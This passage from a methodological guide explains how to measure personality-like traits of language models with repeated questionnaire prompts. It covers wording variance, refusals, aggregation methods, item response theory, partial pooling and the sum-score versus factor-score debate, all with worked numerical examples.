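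The standard deviation was above 0.3 points on the five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Larger models were more consistent overall, but their trait scores were more extreme, which left their answers less room to vary. The adapted questions, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue", were no more stable than the originals.

How much a standard deviation of 0.3 matters depends on whether it describes answers to single questions or whole trait scores. Tosato and colleagues mostly report the variation in answers to single questions. If 0.3 is such a figure, a trait score averaged over nine questions would vary by only 0.3 / √9 = 0.10 points if the answers shifted independently, and by 0.3 points if they all shifted together. The study doesn't compare the variation within models with the differences between them, so its results don't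 provide a reliability coefficient. Its conclusion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour goes well beyond evidence from questionnaires.

The separate experiments are more useful for planning a study:

- **Question order** mattered only when the questions shared a conversation. A researcher can eliminate this source of error by asking each question in a new one.
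- **Conversation history** made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. As with a high alpha from a single conversation, the greater consistency of the large models is not necessarily evidence of a stable trait.
- **Paraphrasing** increased the variation beyond that from reordering in the four large models, but not significantly in the smaller ones. Four models are too few to support a general rule about size.
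- **Reasoning** before answering mostly increased the variation. The researchers suggest that a model reaches different answers because it produces different justifications each time. Models that reason may therefore need more runs than others.

In the reasoning experiment, many models assigned higher probability to each answer they gave, but their answers varied more between runs. A researcher who estimates this variation from a model's probabilities for a single answer would therefore underestimate it.

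*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which parts of the prompt to vary. The study gave 13 small open models five personas, combined with five versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the item and the answer labels, for a total of 3,125 prompts per item. On the Big Five inventory, switching between supposedly equivalent prompts moved the distribution of answers by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instructions or answer labels had more effect than paraphrasing the item or the persona. For many items, the four incidental components together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona.

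The personas' ranking may still be mostly reliable, because a label set that raises every persona's answers equally changes their level but not their order. Judging the ranking requires estimates of the interactions between the persona and the rest of the prompt, which Schwager and colleagues did not make. They acknowledge that interactions left much of the variation unexplained. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so today's leading models may react less to changes in the prompt. Even so, a researcher with a limited budget should probably vary the instructions and answer labels before paying for a hundred paraphrases of each item.

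### When wordings stop being interchangeable

All these projections assume that the wordings are a fair sample of ways to ask the same thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes sensitivity to superficial changes as a failure of parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between equivalent versions of a test. That description is right only if the versions are equivalent. "How cautious are you?" and "How cautious should an assistant be?" are different questions, so a model could sensibly answer them differently, and averaging the answers would hide that difference.

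Messing requires every wording to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This rule can greatly change how much of the variance is attributed to wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance of the average result. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 per cent. Messing reasonably excluded the fifth wording, because its accuracy would have depended mostly on whether replies fitted within the length limit.

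The same rule could hide real error if applied strictly to trait questionnaires. It would exclude switching the answer labels from the numbers 1 to 5 to the letters A to E, because this changes the answer format. But a claim that one model is more cautious than another isn't meant to hold only when the options are numbered. The labels have no bearing on caution, so any effect they have on the ranking should count as error.

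Wordings that look interchangeable can also differ in content. In one of Schwager and colleagues' examples, the original persona sometimes puts off financial reviews, while a supposedly equivalent version has "financial struggles" and feels the "heavy weight of economic pressure". A higher neuroticism score for the second persona arguably reflects its description correctly. Similarly, only one of the five instructions tells the model to match its answers to its description, which could strengthen the persona's effect.

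A large respondent-by-wording component can appear even when all the wordings measure the same thing. In the 200-call example, models' scores in any two wordings would correlate only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.50, even with an unlimited number of items. If all the pairs correlate at about that level, each wording adds its own error to a common signal, and averaging across wordings works. If scores instead correlate strongly within groups of wordings but weakly between them, the groups probably measure different things.

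In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five question formats. Only five models gave complete enough data for the main analysis, which examined how each model ranked the outcomes. With five formats and five runs, the generalizability coefficient was 0.35. Doubling the runs would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

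The correlations between the formats, however, make the figure of 38 hard to interpret. Asking models to choose between two outcomes gave almost the same ranking as asking them to predict that choice (a correlation of 0.99). Two formats that measured the point at which a model would give up a reward to avoid an outcome correlated at 0.86. Their correlations with the direct choice were 0.01 and −0.29. A researcher who added 33 variations on the direct choice would get a high coefficient for whatever that format measures, but would not learn why the other formats disagree with it. It would be more informative to report a separate result for each group of formats and test which one predicts what the models do.

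The researcher should decide which wordings count as equivalent before seeing any scores, preferably by asking people who don't know the results to judge whether the wordings mean the same thing. Dropping wordings after seeing that their scores disagree will raise the coefficient even if the disagreement was ordinary error. Technical faults, like the cut-off replies on MMLU, are an exception.

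## Combining repeated answers into item and scale scores

A design with 40 items in five wordings produces 200 answers per model, which the researcher must combine into one score. The safest order is to parse each answer, set aside refusals and invalid answers, recode the rest, average the runs within each wording, average the wordings within each item, and then average the items. Using a different order, or doing all the steps at once, can change the score.

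### Parsing the answers

A researcher can ask for a number in a fixed format, let the model write freely and have a second model classify the reply, or read the model's probabilities for the permitted answers. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, supports all three. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of these methods on political surveys, using open models and 32 million simulated answers. Restricting the model's output to the permitted options gave the best overall match with real people's answers, and it also leaves almost nothing to parse.

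Free replies are easier to misread. A model may repeat the scale ("1 = strongly disagree") before it answers, so a program that takes the first number will record a 1. When Contreras's program couldn't find an answer in the required format, it took the last valid number, and a language model then checked every result. Of 258,097 replies, 99.96 per cent were usable. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check whether each rating agreed with the model's explanation.

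### Refusals

Some models decline to answer, often because they say they have no personality. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), eight models refused nearly half of the questions on three self-assessment tests written for people. Xie and colleagues got valid answers to 70 per cent of questions on average, from 50 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87 per cent for Gemini 2.0. Prompts that raised the share of valid answers also shifted the scores. None of the 25 models that Contreras tested in early 2026 refused more than 0.1 per cent of the time. Those models were newer, but the items and instructions also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

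A refusal should not count as a 3 on a five-point scale. The midpoint means that the statement is neither accurate nor inaccurate, while a refusal gives no position. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) therefore first estimated how likely each model was to avoid a political question, and then estimated its political leaning from the answers it did give. They concluded that unmodified models often avoid taking a position rather than favour one side. Restricting the output to the numbers 1 to 5 hides this behaviour, because a model that would have refused has to pick a number. To record refusals, a researcher can add "prefer not to answer" to the options.

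Ignoring refusals is also risky, because models may refuse selectively. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a political identity before asking for an opinion. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost no one else. An average of its answers would therefore mostly reflect its answers to strong conservatives.

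Resubmitting unanswered prompts can hide how often a model refuses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted them up to five times. If a model refuses half the time and each attempt is independent, only 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent, of its prompts will remain unanswered after the first attempt and five retries. It sensibly reports first-attempt refusal rates separately.

Researchers can check how much missing answers could matter by replacing them all with the lowest possible score, then with the highest. Suppose a model answers an item in six of ten runs, with a mean of 4.0. The mean over all ten runs would be 2.8 if the four missing answers were all 1, and 4.4 if they were all 5. When this range is too wide for the claim, the researcher should report the refusal rate and leave the item unscored. Researchers should set any cutoff in advance, since practice varies. Ahnert and colleagues left results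 with more than 10 per cent invalid answers out of some analyses, while Contreras planned to exclude only models that refused more than 40 per cent of the items.

### Recoding and the order of averaging

If some probes list the options in reverse, the program must first convert each label back to its meaning. It can then recode the reverse-keyed items. For questionnaires with different response scales, *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) puts every answer x on a scale from 0 to 100:

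q = 100 × (x − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

On a scale from 0 to 100, a 4 on a five-point item becomes 75, and "true" on a true-or-false item becomes 100. If the item is reverse-keyed, a score of q becomes 100 − q. Items can still differ in influence even though they now have the same range. If half of a panel's answers to a true-or-false item are "true", their standard deviation is 50. A standard deviation of one point on a five-point item is only 25 on the new scale, so the true-or-false item would have more effect on which models score high.

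Averaging in steps, first within each item and then across items, gives every item the same weight. Suppose a model answers one caution item in all 20 runs, with a mean of 4.0. It refuses another item in 15 of 20 runs, and its five remaining answers have a mean of 2.0. Averaging in steps gives (4.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 3.0. Pooling all 25 answers gives (20 × 4.0 + 5 × 2.0) / 25 = 3.6, because the item with more valid runs counts four times as much. Pooling also gives less weight to wordings that the model refuses more often. Contreras averaged all items and runs at once, which is harmless when nearly every answer is valid.

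If a model never answers some items, averaging in steps can still leave response bias in the scale score. Suppose a balanced ten-item scale loses two of its reverse-keyed items. Five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items remain, so a quarter of any response bias stays in the score. With a bias of 0.8 points, the score would be 0.2 points too high. Averaging the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, then averaging the two results, removes this error.

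### Mean, median or majority

There are five common ways to turn repeated answers to one prompt into a number.

| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single greedy answer (temperature zero) | The most probable option | Hides how close the other options were |
| Majority answer over runs | The most probable option, found by sampling | Often produces ties between models |
| Median over runs | The middle of the model's answers | Misses small shifts |
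| Mean over runs | The average of the model's answers at that temperature | Has sampling error, and treats the steps of the scale as equal |
| Expected value from option probabilities | The same average, without sampling error | Needs probabilities that match the model's actual answers |

Suppose model A chooses options 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30, and model B chooses them with probabilities 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.40. The most probable answer and the median are 4 for both models. Their means are 3.75 and 4.20, so only the mean shows that B tends to answer higher.

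*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these methods on models' ratings of text quality. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the mean agreed with human preferences more often than the most probable rating did. The most probable rating also produced the most ties. On a nine-point scale, it tied 17 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and the mean picked the better text in about 70 per cent of those ties. Traits have no human preference to serve as the right answer, but using the most probable answer to score them creates the same problem with ties.

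The mean rating has less of an advantage over the most probable rating when a model reasons in writing first, because the model then gives nearly all the probability to one rating. For Llama, the mean was 7 percentage points more accurate without reasoning and 3 points more accurate with it.

Temperature zero makes answers look more stable than they are. As Messing explains, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, even when the alternatives are almost as likely. A model that gives 4 a probability of 51 per cent and 2 a probability of 49 per cent would answer 4 in all 20 runs, and a small change to the prompt could make it answer 2 in all of them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports nearly identical results from repeated runs at temperature zero, but this would be expected even if the probabilities were split almost evenly between answers. *Evaluation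 Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) also used temperature zero, but checked other temperatures for one model and found that its accuracy changed by no more than 6 per cent. This gives some support for using a single answer to estimate an average, but does not show how much individual answers vary.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Xie and colleagues still ran their tests five times at that setting and averaged the results. It is usually better to sample at the temperature people will use with the model and to report the spread.

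### When option probabilities work

If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five options, the expected value is

expected value = (1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

If a model provides the probability of each answer option, one call can replace dozens of runs. For the seven models whose probabilities Contreras could obtain, the expected values calculated from them correlated 0.999 on average with the means of 30 runs. The other 18 models did not provide probabilities. Some services return only the 20 most probable pieces of text, which may leave out an answer option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, add that a model that reasons before answering has no simple next-word probability for its final answer.

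Even when the probabilities are available, they can mislead. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of a reply's first word often don't match the answer in the full text, especially where the model is likely to refuse. Suppose a model would begin "I don't have personal preferences" 90 per cent of the time and give a number 10 per cent of the time. The formula divides by the total probability of the five options, so the score would look precise but reflect only the 10 per cent of replies that give a number.

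Ahnert and colleagues advise against methods based on these probabilities. They presented the options in full or as letters, in the original or reverse order. They then measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-word probabilities and 0.74 when the models had to choose one permitted option. Contreras got a much better result, possibly because the models had to put the number in a fixed place in their reply. A researcher using probabilities should first compare them with sampled answers on a few dozen items. Even accurate probabilities remove only the variation between runs, so the researcher still needs several wordings.

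### When one number is not enough

If a model answers the item "I check with the user before I delete files" twenty times, with ten answers of 1 (very inaccurate) and ten of 5 (very accurate), its mean and median are both 3. A model that answers 3 every time has the same mean and median. Reporting the standard deviation would reveal the difference, since it is 2.05 for the first model and zero for the second.

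The researcher should then find out where the split comes from. If all the 1s come from one wording and all the 5s from another, the model is answering consistently within each, and the wordings may differ in meaning. If both answers occur under the same wording, the model is unstable on that item. The following rules cover most cases:

- If answers to the same prompt cluster at both ends of the scale, report the share at each end.
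- If scores differ between contexts that matter to users, such as medical and financial questions, report a score for each context. The difference should reappear in new runs.
- If the contexts differ only in something irrelevant to the trait, such as the answer labels, average them and include the difference in the standard error.
- If the decision depends on rare extreme answers, report how often they occur, whatever the mean is.

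Timoneda's comparison of two versions of Grok shows why separate scores for liberal and conservative users can be necessary. On abortion, the newer version stopped adapting its position to liberal users but still adapted it to conservatives. An average over all users can stay the same despite such a change.

### The graded response model

The mean treats all items as equally demanding. Item response theory, a family of statistical models widely used in educational testing, instead estimates the properties of each item along with the respondents' trait levels. For ratings, the usual choice is the graded response model, which gives the probability that a respondent chooses option k or a higher one:

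P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Here θ is the respondent's trait level, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The threshold bₖ is the trait level at which the respondent has an even chance of answering k or higher, so a five-point item has four thresholds. The discrimination *a* measures how sharply the probability rises with the trait. The probability of answering exactly 4 is the probability of answering at least 4 minus the probability of answering 5. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gives reverse-keyed items a negative discrimination, so those answers do not need recoding.

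Suppose two caution items have the same discrimination (a = 1.5). "I mention possible risks" is easy to agree with and has thresholds of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 1.0. "I refuse any task that carries a risk" is harder, with thresholds of −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A language model with average caution (θ = 0) has an expected answer of 3.7 to the easy item and 2.1 to the hard one. If it answers both, its mean is about 2.9. If it refuses to answer the hard item, its mean rises to 3.7, although its caution has not changed. The graded response model avoids this error because it accounts for how easy each item is to agree with and leaves out missing answers.

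This works only if a refusal gives no further information about the trait, given the other answers. A language model may well refuse questions about risk because it is cautious. In that case, the researcher needs to model refusals separately, as in the two-step method of Wachter and colleagues.

Scoring usually starts from a prior distribution for θ, typically a normal one, and updates it with the answers. The mean of the resulting posterior distribution is the score, and its standard deviation is the standard error. The posterior variance is roughly 1 / (1 + information), where information is how much the answers narrow down θ. If each of ten items contributes 0.5 to the information, the standard error is 1/√6 = 0.41. If the model refuses four of them, the standard error rises to 1/√4 = 0.50.

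Treating 20 runs of ten items as 200 separate items would reduce the standard error to 1/√101, or 0.10. This is far too small, because the 20 answers to each item all share the model's reaction to that item.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, show how to turn these standard errors into a reliability coefficient for the whole set:

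reliability = variance of the scores / (variance of the scores + mean posterior variance)

If the scores have a variance of 0.60 and the mean posterior variance is 0.25, the reliability is 0.71. Choi and colleagues applied the model to language models that rate texts and images, treating the rated material as respondents and different prompts as items.

### Where the item parameters come from

The method is only as accurate as its thresholds and discriminations. Large samples of people give precise estimates of both, but these apply to language models only if models answer as people with the same trait level do. That is doubtful because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias accounts for far more of the differences between models than between people. Researchers who used discriminations estimated from people would misinterpret much of this bias.

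Estimating the parameters from language models avoids this problem but requires many models. A 60-item scale with five options has 300 item parameters, and 25 models give only 1,500 item scores to estimate them from. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, errors in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the errors took four times as many models. Wachter and colleagues calibrated 105 items on 630 answers per item, but the answers came from only six models, four of which were fine-tuned versions of the other two. Their thresholds may not apply well to models outside those two families.

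Some models never use part of the scale. Choi and colleagues give the example of a judge that answers only 3, 4 or 5. Its answers determine two thresholds instead of four, so its item parameters are not comparable with those of a judge that uses all five options.

Personas make it easier to collect enough respondents. Okada and colleagues had nine models play 50 synthetic personas with known trait levels. But item parameters from such a study describe how items distinguish between personas, and may not suit a comparison of the models themselves. For a panel of 25 models with few missing answers, the ordinary mean is usually the better choice.

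The evidence for item response theory comes mostly from tests of ability, where answers are right or wrong. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that item response theory recovers the correct ranking when simple averages fail because systems have skipped items of unequal difficulty. Its experiments outside language processing fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data, which favours that model. *Position* (2025) notes that two systems with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability scores if their mistakes fall on items with different discriminations. The same can happen with trait scores. Factor scores also weight items unequally, so they raise the same question of whether unequal weights are worth having.

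### Probabilities as responses

Takayama and Shimizu combine item response theory with option probabilities. They enter the probability that a model gave to the correct option, such as 0.7, instead of recording whether it answered correctly. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, they enter 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models without them improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models without them.

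The method makes the strong assumption that both kinds of response have the same average for a given ability. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6 when scored by probability, but averages 1 when scored right or wrong if it always picks the most probable option. Takayama and Shimizu found such a gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. For 22 models with both kinds of data, the right-or-wrong records generally produced higher ability scores. When they converted the probabilities into right or wrong answers by taking the top option, much of the difference in average scores disappeared.

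A trait item has no correct option, so the method does not apply directly. A researcher could rescale the expected rating to run from 0 to 1, which would turn 3.75 into 0.69, but Takayama and Shimizu did not test this. The gap they found still suggests that trait studies should not compare greedy answers from one model with expected values from another.

### Partial pooling

A model with few valid answers can get an extreme score by chance. Partial pooling reduces this risk by moving each score towards the group mean:

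adjusted score = group mean + w × (score − group mean)

w = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + squared standard error)

The weight w is the reliability of that particular score. Suppose the group mean is 3.0 and the variance of true scores is 0.10. Model A scores 3.8 with a standard error of 0.45, so w is 0.33 and its adjusted score is 3.26. Model B scores 3.5 with a standard error of 0.15, so w is 0.82 and its adjusted score is 3.41. The adjustment therefore moves A from above B to below it. If all the standard errors were equal, the adjustment would bring the scores closer together but keep them in the same order.

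The new order is also uncertain. After the adjustment, the probability that B is the more cautious model is only about 69 per cent. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that a ranking without uncertainty can look decisive when it mostly reflects noise. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) simulated eleven models with known success rates. Eighty trials per model were not enough to separate two models with adjacent ranks, and ranking by averages put them in the wrong order.

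Partial pooling lowers the average error across a group, but it makes truly unusual models look more ordinary. The adjusted scores also depend on which models are in the group, so adding several reckless models would lower the other models' adjusted caution scores. This is a problem when a buyer wants to know whether one model meets a fixed standard. The prior in the graded response model likewise pulls posterior means towards the average. A researcher who publishes adjusted scores should therefore include the unadjusted scores and their standard errors.

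### The same answers scored three ways

In this invented example, a model receives each of five caution items 20 times in the same wording. It refuses to answer item 4 in 15 of the 20 runs. The answers are already recoded, and the counts are listed in order from response 1 to response 5.

| Item | Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | Majority answer | Mean of the item | Sum of answers / valid runs |
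|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 10, 4 | 4 | 3.80 | 76 / 20 |
| 2 | 9, 0, 0, 0, 11 | 5 | 3.20 | 64 / 20 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 8, 7, 2 | 3 | 3.40 | 68 / 20 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 10 / 5 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 5, 9, 6 | 4 | 4.05 | 81 / 20 |
| **Scale score** | | **3.60** | **3.29** | **299 / 85 = 3.52** |
| **Standard error** | | **0.51** | **0.36** | **0.21** |

The standard errors are calculated as if the five items were a sample of possible caution items, and they do not include any error from the wording. The pooled score has the smallest standard error, but it gives item 4 only a quarter of the weight of each other item. If the researcher treated the 85 answers as independent, the pooled score's standard error would fall to 0.14, which is much too low. The mean of the item means, 3.29, is the best single score here, but the researcher should separately report that the model's answers to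 item 2 split 9 to 11 between the two extremes.

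## Choosing between sum scores and factor scores

A sum score, such as the mean of the item means, gives every item the same weight, even if some items reflect caution much better than others. A factor score gives the better items more weight, based on a factor model of the answers. If the researcher knew the right weights, the factor score would always be at least as reliable as the sum score. The gain is usually small, though, and weights estimated from a few dozen language models can be inaccurate enough to make the factor score worse than the sum score.

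### Three ways to weight the items

Factor scores, like omega, are based on the model x = λf + e for each item, where f is the factor, λ is the item's loading and e is the remainder. If the items and the factor are in standard units, the remainder has a variance of θ = 1 − λ². With one factor, the best-known methods all weight each item in proportion to λ/θ, which is large when the item is closely related to the factor. They differ only in what they divide the weighted sum by, which depends on S, the sum of λ²/θ over all the items.

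| Method | Weight of an item | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (Thurstone) | (λ/θ) / (1 + S) | Come as close as possible to the factor, on average across respondents |
| Bartlett | (λ/θ) / S | Average out to each respondent's own factor value over repeated measurements |
| Correlation-preserving (McDonald; Anderson and Rubin) | (λ/θ) / √(S × (1 + S)) | Give the scores the same variance as the factor |

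The last method has two versions for questionnaires that measure several traits. Anderson and Rubin's version makes the trait scores uncorrelated, while McDonald's gives them the same correlations that the factor model estimates between the traits.

Suppose a weak caution scale has three items with loadings of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The remainders have variances of 0.84, 0.7975 and 0.75, so S is 0.7777, and the three values of λ/θ add up to 1.7071. A respondent who is one standard deviation above the mean on every item gets these scores:

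regression: 1.7071 / 1.7777 = 0.96

Bartlett: 1.7071 / 0.7777 = 2.20

correlation-preserving: 1.7071 / √(0.7777 × 1.7777) = 1.45

The same answers therefore put the respondent anywhere from one to more than two standard deviations above average in caution. The three methods still rank respondents identically, because each score is a constant multiple of the others. The regression score is the Bartlett score multiplied by S / (1 + S), which is 0.44 here. This factor pulls scores towards the group mean, as partial pooling does, and the pull is strong because three weak items contain little information about the trait.

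If a respondent's caution is truly one standard deviation above the mean, their Bartlett scores will average 1.0 over many repetitions and their regression scores only 0.44. But a single Bartlett score has a typical error of 1.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for a regression score. Giving every respondent the group mean would produce a typical error of 1.0, so on this scale the group mean is a better estimate of one respondent's level than their Bartlett score.

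### Why the answers do not settle the factor

Factor scores are only estimates, even when the researcher knows the exact loadings. The three-item scale provides three answers per respondent, but the model has four unknowns: the factor and three remainders. Beauducel, Harms and Hilger (2016) point out in *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* that a factor model always has more factors and remainders than observed variables, so nobody can calculate the factor values exactly. Psychologists call this problem indeterminacy.

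Determinacy, written ρ, is the correlation between the regression score and the factor. With one factor,

ρ² = S / (1 + S)

For the weak scale, ρ² is 0.7777 / 1.7777 = 0.4375 and ρ is 0.66. The rest of the factor's variance, 1 − ρ² or about 0.56, is uncorrelated with any of the answers.

The lowest possible correlation between two sets of factor values that fit the same data follows from this split. Write the factor as f = r + u, where r is the regression score and u is the part unrelated to the answers. Now reverse the sign of u for every respondent, which gives a second set of values, f* = r − u. The new values have the same variance as the old ones and the same correlation with every item, so they fit the model equally well. The correlation between the two sets is

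ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

For the weak scale this is 2 × 0.4375 − 1, or about −0.13. In this worst case, two researchers could assign caution values that fit the loadings and the answers perfectly, yet tend slightly to rank the respondents in opposite orders. If the u parts of the two sets were unrelated, the sets would correlate at ρ², or about 0.44.

With six loadings of 0.80, S is 10.67, ρ² is 0.91, and the lowest correlation rises to 0.83. The respondent who is one standard deviation above the mean on every item gets 1.14 by regression and 1.25 by Bartlett, so the choice of method hardly matters. Adding more weak items also raises the lowest correlation, which would be 0.51 with 12 items like those in the weak scale.

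A sum score is a definite number, but it leaves the respondents' levels of caution as uncertain as the regression score does. Omega for the sum of the three weak items is 0.43, so the sum correlates 0.66 with the factor, the same as the regression score.

The formula for ρ also assumes that every respondent has the same loadings. Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025) cite earlier research in which determinacy fell considerably when loadings differed between respondents, and fell more for Bartlett scores than for regression scores. Language models could well differ in this way, since some respond to an item's content much more than others do.

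### How much the right weights can gain

In the three-item example, the optimal weights raise the reliability from 0.433 to 0.437. The correlation between the sum score and the factor score is

r = √(omega / ρ²)

which is √(0.433 / 0.437), or 0.995. A researcher can calculate this from the loadings before computing any scores. The gain is small whenever the loadings are similar, whether they are all high or all low.

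With a single factor, the choice among the three factor-score methods doesn't affect reliability either. Beauducel and colleagues proved both this and the same result for uncorrelated factors that each have their own items. In their simulations of questionnaires with six factors, the methods were about equally reliable when each item loaded on only one factor. When items also had small loadings on other factors, and the factors correlated at 0.30, the regression score was notably more reliable. The results were much the same with 500 and 1,000 respondents.

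The regression score does better because its weights use the correlations between factors, so answers about one trait help to estimate another. Suppose the questionnaire also has three conscientiousness items with loadings of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the two traits correlate at 0.60. The reliability of the regression score for caution rises from 0.44 to 0.52. But a respondent one standard deviation above the mean on every caution item now scores 1.22 if they are also one standard deviation above the mean on every conscientiousness item, and 0.52 if they are one below.

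Some of the extra reliability therefore comes from consistent variation in conscientiousness. The squared correlation between the caution score and caution itself rises only from 0.44 to 0.49. The scores for the two traits also correlate at 0.81, although the traits themselves correlate at 0.60. This is a serious drawback for language models, because response bias may produce much of the correlation between traits, and the regression weights would carry bias from one scale into the other. Fitting a separate one-factor model to each scale prevents this.

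### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have argued about sum scores for decades, and the latest debate began with *Thinking twice about sum scores* (McNeish and Wolf, 2020). McNeish and Wolf argued that adding up answers amounts to using a factor model in which all loadings are equal and all error variances are equal. Factor scores from that model correlate exactly 1.00 with the sum scores. They concluded that equal weights need evidence like any other model, and that a validation study which allowed unequal loadings does not support a sum score.

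McNeish and Wolf's main example used six ability tests taken by 301 pupils. Two pupils had the same sum score of 28, but their factor scores were 1.43 and −0.88. The first did well on the three verbal tests, which had loadings of about 0.8, and the second did well on the three speed tests, which had loadings of about 0.2. The one-factor model behind these scores fitted the data badly. When they split the tests into two scales, sum scores and factor scores shared 99 per cent of their variance on the verbal scale and 96 per cent on the speed scale. The example is strong evidence against adding up items that measure different things, but only weak evidence against equal weights.

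Widaman and Revelle (2024), in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, similarly object that neither kind of score from the one-factor model has a valid interpretation. They accept that researchers should check a scale's structure first, and consider sum scores adequate for much research after that. They value equal weights because these are the same in every study.

McNeish defended factor scores with simulations in *Psychometric properties of sum scores and factor scores differ* (2023). Factor scores were more reliable than sum scores by 0.04 to 0.07 and correlated more strongly with the true scores by 0.02 to 0.04. Their sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, was higher by 4 to 8 percentage points. These differences appeared even though the two kinds of score correlated at 0.96 or 0.98, which many researchers would take to mean that they are interchangeable.

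The gains from factor scores depend on how much the items' loadings differ. As Widaman and Revelle point out, the least favourable condition for sum scores had 15 items, of which seven had loadings of 0.95, one had 0.40 and seven had 0.30. Omega for the sum of all 15 is 0.914. Dropping the eight weak items raises it to 0.985, which is also the reliability of the optimally weighted score of all 15. A researcher who removed the weak items would therefore lose nothing by using equal weights, provided the remaining items still covered the trait.

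McNeish's simulated data also fitted the factor model perfectly, which real data never do. Widaman and Revelle prefer simulations by Liu and Pek, who varied the loadings, the sample size and the amount of error in the model. Neither kind of score was better overall. Factor scores did better in some conditions, but only when the sample was large and the model nearly correct.

Widaman and Revelle compared sum scores and factor scores using 4,000 people's answers to 70 Big Five items. They estimated factor weights on a random sample of 250 people, used the five trait scores to predict eight outcomes, and applied the same equations to the other 3,750 people. They repeated this 100 times. For self-rated health, both kinds of score had a multiple correlation of 0.43 in the original samples. Among the other people, the correlation fell to 0.39 for sum scores and 0.34 for factor scores. Sum scores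 did at least as well as factor scores on all eight outcomes. With 1,000 people in the original samples, the correlations for health were 0.40 for sum scores and 0.38 for factor scores, and factor scores were slightly better for one outcome, visits to an emergency room.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to factor scores, because a five-factor solution for 70 items requires 350 weights. A one-factor model for a single scale needs far fewer, and its performance would drop less in a new sample. But the comparison uses real data and measures what a user of the scores would care about.

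*Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) gives a more theoretical defence of sum scores. In a wide range of models for yes-or-no items, respondents with a higher sum score have more of the trait on average. This result requires that a single trait explains the correlations between items, and that the probability of a "yes" never falls as the trait increases. It holds even when items have unequal loadings, meaning that some measure the trait better than others, so it answers part of McNeish and Wolf's argument.

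McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it applies to most research. With rating scales, the ordering holds only approximately, and the distortion grows with fewer items and more answer options. With several traits, the ordering breaks down quickly. It also holds only on average, so a particular respondent with a higher sum may still have less of the trait. McNeish worries more that researchers will take the defence of sum scores as permission to skip validation. A 2017 review by Flake, Pek and Hehman found validity evidence for only 2 per cent of 124 newly written scales.

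In their rejoinder, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom agree that in many cases a researcher should show that a suitable model fits before using the sum score. They add that equal weights are easier to explain to the people who receive the results. Both sides now want researchers to check that the items belong together, and they mainly disagree about whether unequal weights are worth the extra effort. The answer depends heavily on the number of respondents, and panels of language models are much smaller than any of the samples in this dispute.

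### Weights from a few dozen models

The three-item caution scale shows how badly the weights can go wrong. With three items, the squared loading of the first item is

λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

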